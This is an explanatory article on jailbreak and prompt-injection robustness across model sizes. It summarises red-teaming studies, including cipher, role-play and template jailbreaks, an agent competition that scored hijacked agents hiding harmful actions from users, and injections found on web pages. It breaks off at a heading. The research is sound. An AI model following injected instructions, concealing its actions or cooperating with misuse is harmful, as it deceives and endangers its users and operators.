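# When larger language models in the same family are easier to jailbreak than smaller ones

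## Jailbreaks, prompt injections and model families

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Developers usually release such models in several sizes at once. They measure size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The smallest can run on a phone, while the largest need data-centre hardware.

Larger models in a family are nearly always more capable. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for five models, ranging from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, scores rise with model size from 60.0 to 85.2. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, they rise from 37.5 to 89.2. A few benchmarks have exceptions to this pattern, most of which involve the 26-billion-parameter model, which uses only 3.8 billion of its parameters at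 a time.

Larger models in a family often resist attacks better than smaller ones. However, *JailBound* (2026), which compared several sizes of Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma, found that attacks worked best on a middle size in each family: the 14-billion-parameter model in Qwen2.5, the 9-billion in Qwen3.5 and the 12-billion in Gemma. These models were more capable than the smaller ones in their families but easier to attack. Such a case, where a larger model resists an attack less well than a smaller one in the same family, is called a *reversal*. Reversals are puzzling because extra parameters help with almost everything else.

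### Safety training and the two kinds of attack

After pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model has learned from huge quantities of internet text and will continue almost any text it receives, harmful or not, so developers train it further. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes the usual sequence, in which the model learns first from a small set of ideal answers and then from reinforcement learning, which rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer. *Safety training* is the part of this later work that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *Adversarial training* uses examples of attacks, each paired with the right response. Both change what the model tends to do with the knowledge it gained in pretraining, but neither reliably deletes that knowledge, and an attacker can try to undo the change.

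A *jailbreak* is an input written to make a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. A *prompt injection* is an instruction that someone places in text the model processes, such as a web page or an email, and that the model follows against the wishes of its user or operator (whoever runs the product built on the model). *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that the jailbreaker is typically the user, who controls the model's input. The author of an injection may never use the model directly, and the user is often the victim. NIST explains that injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through one channel, so nothing in the format guarantees that the model will treat a sentence in an email only as data.

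Many security writers also use "prompt injection" for attacks in which a user overrides the operator's instructions. They call this kind "direct" and the kind hidden in outside text "indirect". Below, "prompt injection" on its own always means the indirect kind. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection attacks that uses the wider sense, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, which are forbidden content and the model's safety training, and an injection by its mechanism. An attack can be both or only one. Text that makes a support bot recommend a competitor is only an injection, because it breaks the operator's rules but produces nothing harmful. If a model has no operator instructions to override, a role-play request for forbidden content is only a jailbreak.

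The difference matters for the question of size because the two attacks test different abilities. To resist a jailbreak, a model has to recognise a harmful request through its disguise. An injected instruction may be harmless in itself ("forward this message") but wrong to follow because of where it came from. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not obviously help it resist such instructions.

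### How developers build a family

A *model family* is a set of models of different sizes that one developer releases as one generation, trained on similar data with similar methods. Some researchers use the term more broadly. For example, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, call all Qwen models a family and each generation, such as Qwen2.5, a series. The narrower sense is more useful here because data and methods change a good deal between generations.

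The simplest way to make a family is to pretrain each size separately on the same data. Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes something close to this, with eight models of 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters and a common corpus of about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). But the amount of pretraining data can also differ within a family. In Google's Gemma 2 family, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), the 2-billion-parameter model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, the 9-billion on 8 trillion and the 27-billion on 13 trillion. Training compute, the total arithmetic done in training, grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens, so the 9-billion model took about eighteen times the compute of the 2-billion model despite being only about four and a half times its size.

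*Scale* can mean parameter count or training compute, which don't always rise together. Parameter count is ambiguous too, because some models are "mixtures of experts" that use only part of the network for each token. The largest Qwen3 model, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token. Below, "size" and "larger" refer to total parameters unless a sentence mentions compute.

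Many small models are made using larger ones. In *distillation*, a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one, its teacher. Developers often combine this with pruning, which removes parts of a trained network and keeps the rest as a starting point. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models of Llama 3.2 by pruning Llama 3.1 and then distilling, and that Google trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models on a larger teacher's predictions. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the French company Mistral pruned a 24-billion-parameter parent to 14 billion parameters and retrained the result with the parent as teacher. Mistral then repeated the process on each new model, going down to 8 billion parameters and then to 3 billion.

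Post-training, the stage that includes safety training, may also differ by size. In Qwen3, the largest single-network model (32 billion parameters) and the largest mixture model (235 billion) went through a four-stage process with two rounds of reinforcement learning. The other six were distilled, meaning they learned by imitating those two. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) finds the same split between large and small models in the reports on DeepSeek-R1 and Magistral. The reason is practical, since in DeepSeek's own test a distilled model averaged 71.55 across benchmarks, against 58.45 for one that had only reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning left Mistral's smallest reasoning model, at 3 billion parameters, rambling and repetitive, so the company added a round of distillation for that size alone.

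Although these choices were not about jailbreaks, they mean that a large model and a smaller one in the same family may have learned to refuse in different ways. If one is easier to jailbreak in a test, that alone doesn't show that the difference in parameter count is the cause.

### What a comparison within a family can show

Comparisons across developers are a worse way to measure the effect of size, because companies differ in their data, their rules about what a model should refuse and the effort they put into safety training, and any of these differences can outweigh it. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found that vulnerability to jailbreaks fell steeply with size within both the Llama and Qwen families. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral's Mixtral did not fit the pattern, and including them made parameter count an unreliable predictor of vulnerability. *Systematic Evaluation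 of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that size did not predict robustness. That result is compatible with a real effect of size that other differences between the models obscured.

Models in the same family usually share a tokenizer (the scheme that cuts text into tokens), most of their training data and one developer's policy on harmful content, which rules out many other explanations for why one is easier to jailbreak. Comparing them is still not a controlled experiment, because they can differ in training tokens, teacher models, post-training and architecture as well as parameter count. In Gemma 4, for example, the 12-billion-parameter model takes in raw images and sound, while the others pass images through a separate network first.

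Random variation in training also affects which jailbreaks work on a model, more than most testing allows for. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started from 1-billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 collections of data, with three runs for each collection. Runs on the same data differed only in a random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, then tested each of the resulting 150 models on about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Two copies from one pretraining run broke on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for different runs on the same data, only slightly above the 0.779 for runs on different data. The same attack template worked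 best on both models in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

How *often* a model broke depended more on the data, which accounted for 49% of the variance. The pretraining run accounted for 32%, and the reshuffled safety training for the rest. This matters for reversals because a developer normally releases a single run at each size. In these experiments, the estimate of one model's average vulnerability had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. If models of different sizes in a family vary by the same amount, the gap between two of them has a standard error of about 4.9 points (3.44 times the square root of 2), and a gap much under 10 points could be chance. This is only a rough guide because the models were small, and repeating the exercise at 7 billion parameters would take something like 15,000 hours on a high-end chip for every run. Still, chance could explain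 a narrow peak at one middle size, but it is fairly unlikely to explain a steep fall across a whole family.

### Measuring resistance against size

The usual measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attack attempts that a *judge* (a person, program or model) counts as successful. Wang and colleagues, for instance, put 70 harmful questions to each model under each attack, and a language model trained for the purpose marked each reply as safe or unsafe. If 21 of the 70 replies are marked unsafe, the ASR is 30%. Judges make mistakes, which can distort comparisons between model sizes.

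ASRs for several model sizes can be plotted as a curve. The names for its possible shapes come from research on performance in general, much of it prompted by the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), written by the contest's organizers, uses "larger" to mean more training compute, but the same shapes apply to parameter count. Under *standard scaling*, performance improves steadily as models get larger. Under *inverse scaling*, it gets steadily worse. Under *U-shaped scaling*, it falls and then recovers, and under *inverted-U scaling*, it rises and then falls. For attacks, performance means resistance, so a low ASR is good. The figures below are invented.

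| Shape of performance | ASR at 1 billion | ASR at 4 billion | ASR at 12 billion | ASR at 30 billion | Shape of the ASR curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scaling | 60% | 45% | 30% | 15% | Falls |
| Inverse scaling | 15% | 30% | 45% | 60% | Rises |
| U-shaped scaling | 20% | 45% | 50% | 25% | Inverted U |
| Inverted-U scaling | 50% | 25% | 20% | 45% | U |

The last column can mislead readers of this literature, because a U in performance is an inverted U in ASR, and vice versa. *JailBound* reports ASR peaks at middle sizes, which the standard vocabulary calls U-shaped scaling because performance recovers in the largest model tested.

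A reversal is a weaker finding than any of these curves because it takes only two models. In the U-shaped row, a tester who correctly measured only the 1- and 4-billion-parameter models would see a reversal and might report inverse scaling, while one who correctly measured only the 12- and 30-billion-parameter models would conclude that larger models are harder to jailbreak. McKenzie and colleagues conclude more generally that even the direction of a trend among smaller models may not hold for larger ones.

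### Four types of attack, and three views of size

The type of attack matters at least as much as the range of model sizes. *Direct requests* ask for the harmful thing without disguise. They are the mildest test, but Wang and colleagues found that 37.3% of 59 small models, all with 5 billion parameters or fewer, failed it more than half the time.

*Optimised strings* are sequences of characters that a program finds by searching for ones that make a model more likely to comply. Many look like gibberish.

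*Attacks in meaningful language* are the broadest type. People can read most of them, including persuasion, role-play and conversations that gradually move towards a forbidden subject. Some give the model a *persona*, a character with its own manner and values, to adopt in a conversation. Others depend on *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt without changing its weights (its parameters). Requests in a cipher or a rare language also belong here because they succeed only if the model can understand them.

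Prompt injections are instructions hidden in text that the model processes. They differ from other attacks in how they reach the model, and *SoK* notes that they can also contain personas and meaningless strings.

Comparing the ASRs of two model sizes requires using the same attack on both, because ASR depends on the type of attack. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* compared plain requests with requests inside public jailbreak templates and found that the templates raised the log-odds of success (the logarithm of successes over failures) by 1.7 to 2.9 for every model. A rise of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, which would raise an ASR of 5% to 28%.

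Researchers have reached three views on how size affects a model's resistance to jailbreaks. The first is that larger models are generally harder to jailbreak, so a reversal, where the larger model is easier, needs a special explanation. The second is that greater ability opens new attacks, because an attacker can exploit a model's ability to read a cipher or sustain a character, which a weaker sibling lacks. The third, which Wang and colleagues reached for small models, is that training data and methods matter more than size, and a reversal mostly reflects a difference in how the developer trained the two siblings.

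## The view that larger models are harder to break

Many jailbreaks disguise a harmful request as fiction, research or part of a game, and they work because the model takes the request at face value. A model that understands text better should recognize more of these disguises. It should also apply its developer's rules more reliably in situations that its safety training never covered, just as it handles unfamiliar problems in other subjects better. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes more capable models as better at both keeping to safety guidelines and reasoning about what a user intends.

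If this is right, larger models should be harder to jailbreak only if their developers have trained them to refuse. A model without safety training has no rules to apply, however well it understands a prompt.

### Anthropic's experiment of 2022

The first large test came from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, took models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters and prepared four versions of each:

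- a plain version, with one sample conversation in its prompt so that it would behave like an assistant
- a prompted version, with fourteen sample conversations showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant
- a rejection-sampling version, which wrote sixteen replies and showed the user only the two that a separate "preference model" scored as least harmful
- a version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which learned to write replies that the preference model scored highly.

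The attackers, 324 crowdworkers in the United States, made 38,961 attempts to get harmful output from an assistant without knowing which version they had. After each conversation they rated their own success from 0 to 4. As a second measure, Ganguli and colleagues scored every reply with the preference model and used the worst score in each conversation.

By the preference model's scores, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three versions showed no trend with size. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend for any version.

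That disagreement weakens the result, because RLHF had trained the models to score well on this kind of measure. Ganguli and colleagues make this point, but it explains why the RLHF models scored well better than it explains why the larger ones scored higher. A more serious problem is that they matched the size of the preference model to the size of the model it trained, so the 52-billion-parameter model had a larger preference model as well as more parameters of its own. The attackers' ratings are also a weak measure. When three other people reviewed a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement with each other and with the original attackers about which attacks had succeeded was only poor to fair, so noise in the ratings could have hidden a real trend.

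Models with rejection sampling were the most resistant overall, although often because their replies were evasive. RLHF models matched them only at 52 billion parameters. Rejection-sampling scores hardly changed with size, so a 2.7-billion-parameter model with rejection sampling did roughly as well as the largest RLHF model.

So the experiment fits the prediction that size helps only in combination with safety training, but on only one of the two measures. The models are also very old by the field's standards, and most of the attackers were amateurs.

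### Resistance relative to the attacker

Crowdworkers do not become more skilled when the target model is larger. Panfilov and colleagues used language models as attackers instead, which let them vary the ability of both attacker and target.

Panfilov and colleagues used 22 open-weight models as attackers, after removing the safety training that would have made them refuse. The 29 targets included models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, along with closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. This gave more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The attackers used four methods, all in meaningful language. Three put the whole attack in a single message, and the fourth spread it over a conversation. For each of 50 harmful requests, the attacker had up to 25 tries, and one success was enough. The researchers then kept the best of the four methods for each pair, so their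 attack success rates are close to the worst case and much higher than a single attempt would give.

Capability here means a score on MMLU-Pro. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its own score. The highest attack success rate (ASR) that any attacker reached against a target fell as the target's score rose. The decline was slow for targets weaker than the best attacker, which scored about 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and steep for stronger targets. When four early Llama models were excluded, the target's score accounted for 83% of the variation in the highest ASR.

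Panfilov and colleagues then modelled success using the *capability gap*. They convert both MMLU-Pro scores to log-odds and subtract the target's from the attacker's. With *a* for the attacker's score and *t* for the target's:

gap = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*))

A positive gap means that the attacker is abler. For each target they fitted a straight line relating the log-odds of a successful attack to this gap. Converted back to percentages, the line becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flattens towards 0% and 100%. The median line across targets gives:

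ASR = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.73 × gap − 0.79))

When attacker and target are equally able, the gap is zero and the formula gives an ASR of about 31%.

Panfilov and colleagues use the same line to forecast how well human attackers will do. They assume that a human attacker has the ability of a model scoring 0.898 on MMLU-Pro. The formula gives this person an attack success rate of 64% against a target that scores 0.80, 11% against one that scores 0.95, and 2% against one that scores 0.98. They conclude that human attacks will become less effective as models pass human ability, and that developers will need automated attackers to find the remaining weaknesses.

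On this account, a model's resistance to jailbreaks depends on how capable the attacker is. A developer might release a model with a low ASR and never change it. If another company then publishes the weights of a much more capable model, attackers can use the new model against the old one, and the old model's ASR rises. The account also implies that larger models need not become safer in practice, because if the best available attackers improve as fast as the targets, the capability gap between them and the ASR both stay the same.

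One weakness of the forecast is that it assumes extra ability helps the target as much as the attacker. Each line comes from one target facing many attackers, so its slope measures how much a better attacker gains, not how much a better target gains. The best evidence for the assumption is that the curve fitted to Qwen2.5 targets closely matched the ASRs of closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, all of which were more capable than any of the attackers. But those companies may also have put more work into safety training, which would lower the ASR for a different reason. Every target also received the same safety instructions, taken from Llama 2, at the start of each conversation, so the test partly measured how well a model follows written rules, which one would expect more capable models to do well.

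The early Llama models are the clearest exceptions. The 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model resisted attacks far better than their MMLU-Pro scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 was resistant because of heavy safety training, which also made it refuse some harmless requests, and that the Llama 3 model had probably had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend. These four are a fair number out of 29 models, and the forecast excludes them because they fit the trend line badly. They show that a developer can make a weak model very hard to jailbreak, at least by these methods.

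New methods could also change this pattern, since the more effective of the four attacks still worked at gaps where the others failed, and people use tactics that none of the four covers. For instance, a person who finds a trick that works for one request will try it on the next. MMLU-Pro may also not be the best measure of an attacker's ability. Success tracked the attacker's scores in social-science subjects more closely than its scores in science and mathematics, which makes sense if these attacks depend on persuasion. Panfilov and colleagues cite only preliminary evidence, from Howe and colleagues (2025), that optimised strings, which involve no persuasion, succeed less often against larger Qwen2.5 models.

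### Plain and disguised requests

MMLU-Pro scores and parameter counts usually rise together within a family, but they are different measures. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* compares models by parameter count. It covers twelve models, and the largest with a published size has 671 billion parameters. Each model received 400 harmful requests, first plain and then wrapped in public jailbreak templates. The table below shows the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 and three of Llama. Its last column comes from a stress test, explained below.

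| Model | ASR, plain | ASR, wrapped | Log-odds shift | ASR, wrapped, in the stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 2.90 | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 2.39 | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 2.06 | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 2.30 | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 2.28 | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.79 | 15.3% |

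The larger model has the lower ASR in every case in the table, for both plain and wrapped requests. Most of the gaps between wrapped ASRs are much wider than the sampling error, which is up to 5 points on each figure.

The templates added 59 points to the ASR of the smallest Qwen2.5 model and only about 11 to that of the largest. Much of this difference comes from the models' different starting rates, which is why the study uses log-odds. The 72-billion-parameter model's plain ASR of 1.8% corresponds to odds of 0.0183 (0.018/0.982), and its wrapped ASR of 12.6% to odds of 0.144 (0.126/0.874). The templates therefore multiplied its odds by about 7.9, and the natural logarithm of 7.9 is 2.06, the shift in the table. Multiplying the smallest model's odds by the same factor would have raised its ASR from 11.8% to 51%, or nearly 40 points. Only the remaining 20 points or so need to be explained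 by a special weakness to the templates.

All twelve shifts lie between 1.7 and 2.9, and the small models' average of 2.33 is only a little above the large models' 2.00. The judge's errors may explain even that difference. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks noticeably inflates a plain ASR of 1.8% but hardly affects one of 12%. When the author assumed that the judge made errors at this rate and caught 90% of real successes, the averages became 2.59 for the small models and 2.56 for the large ones.

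This weakens half of the argument that opened this section. If larger models were especially good at seeing through disguises, templates should have raised their odds of failure by a smaller factor than they did for smaller models, but the difference was slight. The larger models simply started with a lower ASR. The result fits better with the idea that larger models apply their rules more reliably than with the idea that they recognise hidden intent. It does not rule out the second idea, since the templates are public and developers may have trained any of these models on them.

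A small experiment on two of the models gives some support to the idea about intent. The author recorded the models' internal activity on examples of refusal and compliance, and measured the distance between the two groups in standard deviations. The templates reduced this distance from 6.78 to 3.97 in Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, and from 1.58 to 0.36 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which leaves almost no distinction between the groups. But a model can keep the distinction sharp without being large, since Phi-3.5-mini has only 3.8 billion parameters. Its wrapped ASR was 25.4%, about half that of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

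The author also lists several reasons to doubt that size caused the trend. All the models under 8 billion parameters ran on a local machine, compressed to 4 bits per weight. The larger ones ran on commercial services, which may add filters of their own. The rules for choosing each word of a reply also differed between models. The study did not run the same model in both setups, which would have shown how much these differences matter. The Llama comparison also mixes generations, since the two small models are Llama 3.2 and the large one is Llama 3.1, so they are not one family in the sense used here.

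Judge error is the other main worry. One person re-checked a tenth of the replies and agreed with the automatic judge least often on the models with the highest ASRs. Those models also gave many confused replies that neither refused nor clearly complied. These made up 31% of the smallest Qwen2.5 model's replies to wrapped requests. As a worst case, the stress test subtracts every confused reply from the ASR, as if the judge had wrongly counted them all as successes. The small models, apart from Phi-3.5-mini, still average about 40%, compared with about 16% for the large ones.

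Under the stress test, however, the fall within Qwen2.5 is no longer steady. The drop from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters shrinks from almost 20 points to less than 1. Nearly all of the remaining effect lies between 7 and 72 billion parameters, which is also where the study switched from a local machine to commercial services. Each half of the Qwen2.5 trend therefore has a possible explanation other than size. The stress test is extreme, and these explanations are unlikely to account for all of the fall from 70.8% to 12.6%, but the true decline with size could be much smaller than those figures suggest. The study concludes only that size matters a lot for template attacks on small models and may not matter for every attack.

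### Prompt injections

A larger model might keep better track of where an instruction came from, and the main public test of injections agrees, within one family.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers, including Anthropic. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models working as agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. The attack success rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic sells as its large, medium and small models.

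The requirement to hide the action accounts for part of the difference. When Haiku took the harmful action, its final reply met the concealment criteria 41.9% of the time, compared with 37.1% for Sonnet and 23.7% for Opus. Dividing each ASR by the matching figure suggests that the models followed roughly 3.1%, 2.7% and 2.1% of injections respectively. The order stays the same, but Haiku is now about one and a half times as easy to hijack as Opus, down from more than two and a half times using the unadjusted ASRs.

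The three models also ran under different conditions, since Haiku reasoned step by step before acting while Sonnet and Opus had this feature switched off. Kimi K2 was the only model the organisers tested both ways, and 30% of a set of collected attacks succeeded against it when it reasoned and 35% when it did not. If reasoning also helps Claude models resist attacks, Haiku was the easiest of the three to break despite having an advantage, which would slightly strengthen the case for size. The attacks on the three models also differed, because participants could choose which models to attack, though they saw only anonymous names.

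Across all 13 models, ability was only weakly linked to resistance. The correlation between ASR and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31, which could easily be chance in a group this small. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, but Gemini's ASR was 8.5% and Kimi's was 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its resistance more than its ability does. They also note that Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more capable and more resistant than Nova 1 Premier, but those models belong to different generations, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

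Competitors write their attacks for a particular situation and keep improving them, while ordinary web pages contain cruder attacks. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected servers, and confirmed about 15,400 injections. Nearly all were direct commands to abandon the current task. They chose 100 of the injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each model every page in four formats.

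Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed the injection in 4.2% of trials. The rate was 0.6% for medium models, 1.2% for large ones (70 billion and up) and 0.6% for closed models of unknown size. The difference between the medium and large groups is within the range of chance, with 12 successful injections in 2,000 trials for medium models and 14 in 1,200 for large ones. The groups also mix families. The large group includes Llama 3.1, from 2024, while most of the medium group consists of much newer models, three of them from Qwen3.5. The safest reading is that the very small models did worse and that differences in size above 8 billion parameters had no clear effect.

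The format of the page mattered about as much. Across all models, injections worked in 3.9% of trials when the model received plain text and in 1.1% when it received the page's HTML code, which often shows that the page's author hid the instruction from human readers. On plain text, injections worked in 8.0% of trials with small models, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. Some models appeared to resist injections in the longer formats only because the page did not fit into their input and they produced no usable summary.

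Khodayari and colleagues also counted how often a model pointed out the injection. Small models did so in 4.8% of trials, medium ones in 20.7%, large ones in 13.8% and closed ones in 25.1%. This is the most direct evidence here that more capable models recognise attacks more often, although large models again did so less often than medium ones. In six cases, a model warned the user about the injected instruction but followed it anyway.

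### Results in developers' system cards

Developers publish their own test results in a *system card*, a document released with a new model. Anthropic's cards are useful here because the company sells several tiers of model at once, but comparing the tiers by size requires care because it does not publish parameter counts. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the release of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (a version of the same model with extra safeguards), lists the parameter count among the details Anthropic did not disclose. Price and speed give a hint about relative size. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi describes Opus 5 as faster than Fable 5 and half the price, which suggests that the Mythos tier is larger than Opus.

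Several results fit the view that larger models are harder to break. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate recorded on an external prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. The system card for Sonnet 5, a smaller model, reports better resistance to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic places Sonnet 5 below recent Opus and Mythos models on alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developer intends. On safety tests for coding and computer use, however, Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, so either a model from a smaller tier or its predecessor did better.

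One result may be a true reversal. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives attack success rates for a single injection attempt of about 18% for Opus 4.6 and about 14% for Sonnet 4.6. These figures are secondhand and approximate, and the gap is only about 4 points, so they justify little more than a closer look at the original data. Even if the reversal is real, Mythos Preview, apparently the largest of the three models, was by far the most resistant, at 0.1% in the same summary.

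The order also breaks on a broader measure of behaviour. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 on its automated behavioural audit, which covers much more than jailbreaks. Opus 5 came out later, so newer training could explain this. But *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for the next Mythos model, reports that Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 is newer than Opus 5 and appears to be larger, so newer training cannot explain that result. The audit does not give an ASR, but it is still relevant to jailbreaks because the commentary says that Mythos 5.1's relative weaknesses include a readiness to cooperate with misuse and to believe users who claim authorisation without proof.

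## The view that greater ability opens new attacks

Some attacks, such as requests written in a cipher, work only on models that can read them. A small model that cannot decode the request replies with nonsense, however weak its safety training is, while a larger model in the same family may decode the request and answer it. The argument that larger models are harder to jailbreak depends on every model in the family being able to read the attack.

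The argument from comprehension generalises from this case:

1. Some attacks succeed only if the model understands them.
2. Larger models understand more kinds of input.
3. Safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining does.
4. So there is a range of sizes at which a model can follow an attack but has not learned to refuse it.

The premises explain where this range begins, but not why it would end. If refusal never catches up with understanding, the attack success rate keeps rising with size, which is inverse scaling. Explaining a peak at a middle size requires also assuming that the largest models refuse kinds of requests their safety training never included. This is much the same as the first view's claim that more capable models apply their rules better in unfamiliar situations. The two views can therefore both be right about different parts of the same curve.

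A simple formula shows how. Let *u* be the share of attack attempts that a model understands, and *c* the share of those that it complies with:

ASR = *u* × *c*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a small model correctly decodes 5% of encoded requests and complies with 80% of those, for an ASR of 4%. A middle-sized model decodes 70% and complies with 60% of those, for an ASR of 42%. A large model decodes all of them and complies with 15%, for an ASR of 15%. The compliance rate falls with size, as the first view predicts, but the ASR rises before it falls because the share decoded at first grows faster than the compliance rate shrinks.

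### Two ways for safety training to fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known version of the argument. It proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work on models trained to refuse.

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* proposes two reasons that jailbreaks work. The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing it conflicts with the first two aims. The second is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining data is larger and more varied than safety data, so a model acquires skills that its safety training did not cover. The paper's main example is Base64, a common text encoding. Large models learn to read it from the web, but safety training probably contains no harmful requests written in it.

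Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not fix either competing objectives or mismatched generalisation. They attribute competing objectives to what training rewards. Training rewarded InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, for answers that people preferred, but also penalised it for drifting far from its starting point and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. This trade-off exists at any size. Mismatched generalisation can get worse with size because safety training has to cover each new skill, so it is the more natural explanation when a larger model is easier to jailbreak than a smaller one. Wei and colleagues noted that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions written in one simple cipher, and suggested that GPT-5 might.

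They also conclude that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter built on a weaker model, for instance, cannot flag a request it cannot decode.

Both failure modes are still hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could confirm them only indirectly because the models they tested were closed. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and says researchers still have a limited understanding of why safeguards fail under particular attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) suggests that safety training overfits to the patterns it covers, and tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model resists when each is used alone.

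### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo in the spring of 2023. OpenAI replaced both models long ago, but the results still illustrate the argument well. The researchers used 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the developers' own safety testing. They sent each request to both models in 30 formats, including the plain request and some deliberately weakened attacks. They read every reply and marked it as a refusal, a harmful answer or unclear. They also asked one harmless question in each format to check whether the model could follow that format.

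| Format | GPT-3.5 Turbo: harmful | GPT-3.5 Turbo: unclear | GPT-4: harmful | GPT-4: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Encoded request | 3% | 91% | 34% | 0% |
| Strongest combination of attacks | 3% | 97% | 94% | 3% |
| Strongest role-play attack | 97% | 0% | 75% | 6% |
| Request for an encyclopedia article | 3% | 0% | 38% | 16% |

GPT-3.5 failed the harmless question in eight of the 30 formats. GPT-4 had the higher ASR in all eight, and GPT-3.5's never exceeded 6%. Of the 22 formats GPT-3.5 could follow, GPT-4 had the higher ASR in nine, GPT-3.5 had the higher ASR in ten, and they tied in three. So GPT-4 was consistently easier to jailbreak only where GPT-3.5 could not follow the format.

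The results for encoded requests fit the formula closely. GPT-3.5 gave three clear replies, one of them harmful, and GPT-4 gave 32, of which 11 were harmful. Both models complied in about a third of their clear replies, so the whole rise in ASR came from GPT-4 understanding more of the requests, though three replies are far too few to establish a rate for GPT-3.5.

A few results do not fit this view. GPT-3.5 understood the requests for an encyclopedia article and refused 97% of them, while GPT-4 answered 38%. An attack that used sample answers worked on GPT-4 53% of the time and on GPT-3.5 only 6%, although GPT-3.5 had also answered the harmless question correctly in that format. Something other than the ability to read the request made GPT-4 easier to jailbreak in these cases.

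GPT-4's safety training also carried over to encoded text better than one might expect from premise 3. GPT-4 refused 66% of the encoded requests and 94% of the plain ones. Mismatched generalisation is a matter of degree, and a model can refuse many requests of a kind it probably never saw in safety training.

The comparison is weak evidence about size itself. The models belong to different generations, OpenAI did not publish their parameter counts, and it reported that GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. With only 32 requests, each one counts for about 3 percentage points, so many of the smaller gaps could be noise. At least one attack worked on each model for every request, so an attacker who could try every attack would have succeeded equally often against both.

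### Reversals within families

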